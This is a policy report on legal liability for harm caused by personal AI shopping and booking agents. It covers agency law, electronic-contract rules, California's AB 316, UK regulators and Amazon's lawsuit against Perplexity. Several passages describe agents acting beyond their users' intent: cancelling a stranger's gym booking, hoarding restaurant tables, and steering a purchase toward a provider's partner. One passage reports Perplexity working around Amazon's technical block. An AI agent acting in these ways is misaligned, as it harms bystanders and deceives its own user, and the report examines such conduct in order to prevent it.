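Nobody can collect damages from software, so when an agent overspends a shared budget or cancels a stranger's booking, the cost has to fall on the user who gave the instruction, the provider that built or runs the agent, the platform where it acted, or the person it harmed.

The law is clearest about disputes between the two sides of a deal. Outsiders have weaker claims, and no court seems to have decided one over a personal agent. The evidence here therefore comes from statutes, regulators' guidance and a lawsuit between two companies.

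### Why agency law fits software badly

Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent agrees to act for a principal's benefit and under her control. Deals he makes within his authority bind her. That authority includes whatever he can reasonably understand from an incomplete instruction. Suppose she tells him to send a document overnight for up to $100. He may choose a $95 courier over a $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. If he spends $150, he has exceeded his authority and owes the extra $50 himself. The courier might still be able to hold the principal to the full price if she had led it to believe he could spend that much.

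Software can't pay the $50, and the prospect of paying doesn't make it careful. If the Melbourne gym user had put his question to a human assistant, she could not reasonably have read it as permission to remove another member, so she would have been responsible for the removal herself. With a software agent, someone else has to bear her share of the blame, and agency law doesn't determine who.

A shop that deals with an AI agent may also not know whom to sue if the agent isn't labelled as one. A human agent who hides that he is acting for someone else usually becomes a party to the contract, so the other side can at least sue him.

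In agency law, the "third party" in this example is the courier, which this report calls the counterparty. The law's protections for third parties were therefore never meant for the diner who can't find a table. She would have to rely on tort law, which covers wrongs between people who have no contract. If a court treated the agent as a tool, she would probably have to show that its user had been careless. Even then, courts seldom award damages when carelessness causes a stranger to lose only money or an opportunity, so a missed dinner or a slower drive to work would rarely qualify.

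### Electronic contracts and mistakes

American law on electronic contracts is more settled. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted, covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two such programs can make a contract with each other even if no human looks at it. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, concludes that shopping agents can probably bind their users.

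Errors are an exception. A person can cancel a purchase if the system gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct a mistake, even her own. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies can't remove this right in their terms, which is one reason many agents still ask for confirmation before they pay.

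The exception fits personal agents imperfectly. Its wording covers an error a person makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, as when a shopper types 11 instead of 1 at an automated checkout. If the shopper's own agent orders 11, it is less clear that she made the error or that the shop's software was the problem. A court would also have to decide whether a confirmation page counts as a chance to correct the order if only her agent received it.

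These rules divide losses between the buyer and the shop. An agent that books five restaurant tables makes five valid bookings, and if it cancels four of them late, other diners who wanted those tables have still missed out.

### Blaming the AI under California's AB 316

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system and is sued over harm from it can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount, the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

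The words "developed, modified, or used" help because several companies often supply parts of one agent. The Melbourne user ran a freely available program on another company's language model. Under a law like California's, neither he nor the companies could argue in their defense that the agent acted on its own.

But AB 316 doesn't create a right to compensation. An injured person must still prove that the defendant broke a duty to her and caused a loss that courts recognise. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else shares the blame. The diner's case would therefore be little stronger in California than elsewhere.

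There is a good economic reason to make providers bear part of the cost. The first section gave a formula from *Delegation Rights* in which the harm to others is ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where i is what the agent's side spends on precautions. Suppose that ρ₀ is 100, ρ₁ is 1 and the provider must pay a share s of the harm. It then chooses i to minimise

i + 100s / (1 + i),

and so spends 10√s − 1, or nothing if that is negative.

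| Share of the harm that the provider pays | Spending on precautions | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| A quarter | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| All | 9 | 10 | 19 |

A provider that has to pay for a quarter of the harm will prevent most of it. Users could bear the rest of the liability, since they choose the instructions and also need a reason to be careful. The numbers depend on the assumed curve, but the general result holds wherever the first precautions, such as requiring approval before an agent cancels anything, are cheap and effective.

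That suggests the gym should restore the place to the member who lost it, because it can do so easily and its booking system allowed the removal. If it can't, there is a stronger case for charging the agent's provider than the user, who had only asked a question. But the user should pay if he had told the agent to do whatever it took.

### The British view of consumer agents

*Agentic AI and consumers*, published by Britain's competition authority, the CMA, in March 2026, warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", for instance because its provider earns more from some products than from others. Consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision, so a provider whose agent misleads or pressures its customers may be breaking the law. For a hypothetical shopping and finance agent, the CMA recommends confirmation before high-risk actions, strong audit logs, and clear liability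 if the agent goes outside the customer's instructions.

These safeguards mainly protect the agent's own user, so an agent that holds five tables as instructed would satisfy all of them. The CMA discusses harm to the wider public mostly in terms of possible collusion between businesses' pricing agents, which competition law already covers. Its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), makes a business responsible for anything illegal its agent does. But holding a spare table is not normally illegal, and most people who use personal agents aren't acting as businesses.

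On 30 October 2026 the CMA and Britain's regulators for finance, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal agents, according to the CMA.

### Loyalty to the user and duties to everyone else

Riedl and Desai want AI developers to build into their agents the duty of loyalty that human agents owe the people they act for. In their example, an agent finds an item at $450 and at $425, and buys it at $450 because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the cheaper offer. Strict loyalty would forbid that purchase, which would also benefit outsiders, because the seller at $425 would get the sale.

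An agent's loyalty to its user conflicts with other people's interests when the user gains by making them worse off, as with the spare restaurant tables or the side dish removed from a colleague's dinner. The law limits that loyalty only where the act is illegal, since a principal can't authorise an agent to break the law, and these acts are mostly lawful.

Developers' published rules mention other people, but in general terms. Riedl and Desai report that AI companies have largely settled on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In practice, training for harmlessness has focused on things like bomb-making instructions and defamation. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is more specific about bargaining. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. In its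 first Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI asked its models to consider harms to a broad range of people, including the general public. None of these rules specifies how many restaurant tables an agent may hold, and an outsider would find it hard to enforce a company's guidelines for its own model.

An agent that gives even a small weight to strangers' losses can avoid the worst of these harms and stay almost fully loyal to its user in ordinary bargaining. In the restaurant example, the user gained £5 and four other diners lost £160 in total. An agent that counted each pound lost by a stranger as 4p would weigh £6.40 against £5 and release the tables. If it were haggling over a bicycle, the same agent would count the seller's £10 loss as 40p, weigh that against its user's £10 saving, and keep haggling.

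A duty to consider strangers would be hard to follow because an agent seldom knows what they lose. A disloyal provider could also use such a vague duty as an excuse for steering customers to its partners, by calling it fairness to sellers. A few fixed rules would be easier to check: an agent must not lie to the other side, book what the user doesn't intend to use, or change other people's bookings or orders without their consent. Like limits on tough haggling, these rules would have to apply to every provider.

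### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Platforms can shut agents out without waiting for providers to act. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of what the user sees and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

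Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow such agents in its store and, in August 2025, put up a technical barrier. Perplexity released an update that got around it within 24 hours, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity also declined to give the assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon block it, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

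Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit paused that order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

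On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. They worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an AI browser.

The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, and an agent that contacts a shop from its provider's own servers might get a different result. In an earlier case, the same court had held a company liable for causing messages to be sent on Facebook's site. Distinguishing between agents by whose computer sends the request makes sense in a law about access to computers, but it would be a poor guide to liability for harm, because the other customer loses just as much from a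 cancelled booking either way.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the court left its decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies more on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon's, so new evidence about that could still change the outcome.

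The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its customers accept, which shifts attention to users. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the decision leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. He also cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. If only the person operating the software were responsible, Ticketmaster would have had to pursue each broker separately.

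### Protecting customers or keeping out competition

Amazon has also blocked Meta's assistant Muse, the busiest agent in Forter's late-November figures. Amazon first asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. From 20 September, people who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that "an unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had accepted.

Amazon blocked Meta's Muse assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its request for a rehearing, quoted by MLex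 (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to protect themselves and the public from "rogue actions" by agents.

There is some case for letting a platform shut out agents to protect its other customers. The platform sees every account, so it can notice when one agent buys up all the stock or interferes with another customer's order. It can also act at once, whereas a court might take years. But most of Amazon's reported complaints about Muse concern the agent's own user or Amazon itself. Neither those complaints nor the dispute with Perplexity has produced public evidence that these agents harmed other shoppers.

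Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep agents out. It offers its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that places orders with other merchants. Its advertising business took in $78 billion in a year, and agents could skip the adverts. Perplexity responded to the lawsuit by saying that easier shopping brings more sales and happier customers, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). By 26 November, Amazon and Meta were discussing an end to the block on the Muse agent, with advertising and search results as the main obstacles, according to Radar Digital's *Amazon and Meta negotiate unblocking of the Muse AI agent* (2026).

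Blocking agents can also hurt people who don't use them. Agents that compare prices well may push shops to cut prices for everyone, as in the two-shop example, and a block removes that pressure. The Ninth Circuit said keeping Perplexity out "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). The digital-rights group EFF had supported Perplexity's account of who accesses the site. Other shops have let agents in, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026), so customers and regulators will be able to compare the two policies.

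A reasonable compromise would let a platform exclude an agent for what it does, such as exceeding a purchase limit or accessing another customer's account, but not merely because a rival made it. The platform's own agent would have to obey the same rules. Amazon could object that this would force it to serve companies it doesn't trust with its customers' passwords. Security requirements that any provider could meet would answer most of that objection.

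### Tracing the harm and charging the right person

Any rule works only if someone can trace the harm to an agent and the person who pays for that harm can change how the agent behaves.

| Measure | Can the harm be traced? | Does whoever pays control the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identification | To the software, and to the user if the label leads to a verified account | Nobody pays unless another rule applies |
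| Activity records | To a particular action, if outsiders or a regulator can get the records | Nobody pays unless another rule applies |
| Request limits | No need, but the platform must recognise one person behind several accounts | Yes, the user gives up the extra requests |
| Deposits | To an unused booking, though not to the people who missed out | Yes, the user chose what to book |
| Insurance | Only if the injured person can prove a claim | Partly, if the provider's premium depends on its record |

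Identification comes first because the other measures are hard to enforce without it. If a label names only the software, a restaurant can see that an agent made the booking but not that the same person made four others. The label could instead carry a code that the provider can match to a user after a justified complaint, so the restaurant wouldn't need to know the user's name. The main weakness is that providers won't label their agents if platforms use the labels to block them, as Perplexity's refusal shows. Shops could also use the labels to charge agents less and everyone else more. A duty to identify agents would therefore work better alongside the rule against blocking rivals and a rule that shops charge agents and people the same prices.

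Activity records can show what the user asked for and what the agent did. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends them partly because they help a company prove that the user authorised a purchase. The company that keeps the records may therefore have the most to hide, so providers should have to keep them for a fixed period and hand them over to a court or regulator. Records are of little use against congestion, where a thousand agents each do something harmless but together cause a delay.

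A spending limit protects the user's bank account more than it protects strangers. Even with a limit of £1, an agent could make five free restaurant bookings. A limit on requests or open bookings prevents the harm directly, as purchase limits do for concert tickets, and no one has to find the victims afterwards.

Deposits do well on both tests where a business can see the waste. A restaurant knows which booked tables went unused and can keep the deposits without finding out who else wanted those tables. But the money compensates the restaurant, not the other diners, and deposits do nothing about an agent that changes a stranger's order.

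Insurance suits rarer and larger losses, which a user might be unable to pay. Suppose agents cause £5 of insured damage per user each year, and a software change costing £1 per user would halve it. If the provider buys the insurance and its premium rises and falls with its claims, the change saves it £1.50 per user after the cost of the change. If users each pay a flat £5 instead, the provider saves nothing, and the users can't change the software. People who run freely available agents on their own computers may have no provider to insure them, so they would need their own cover. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base premiums, and a liability policy pays only for losses the law recognises, so it would pay nothing to the diner without a table.
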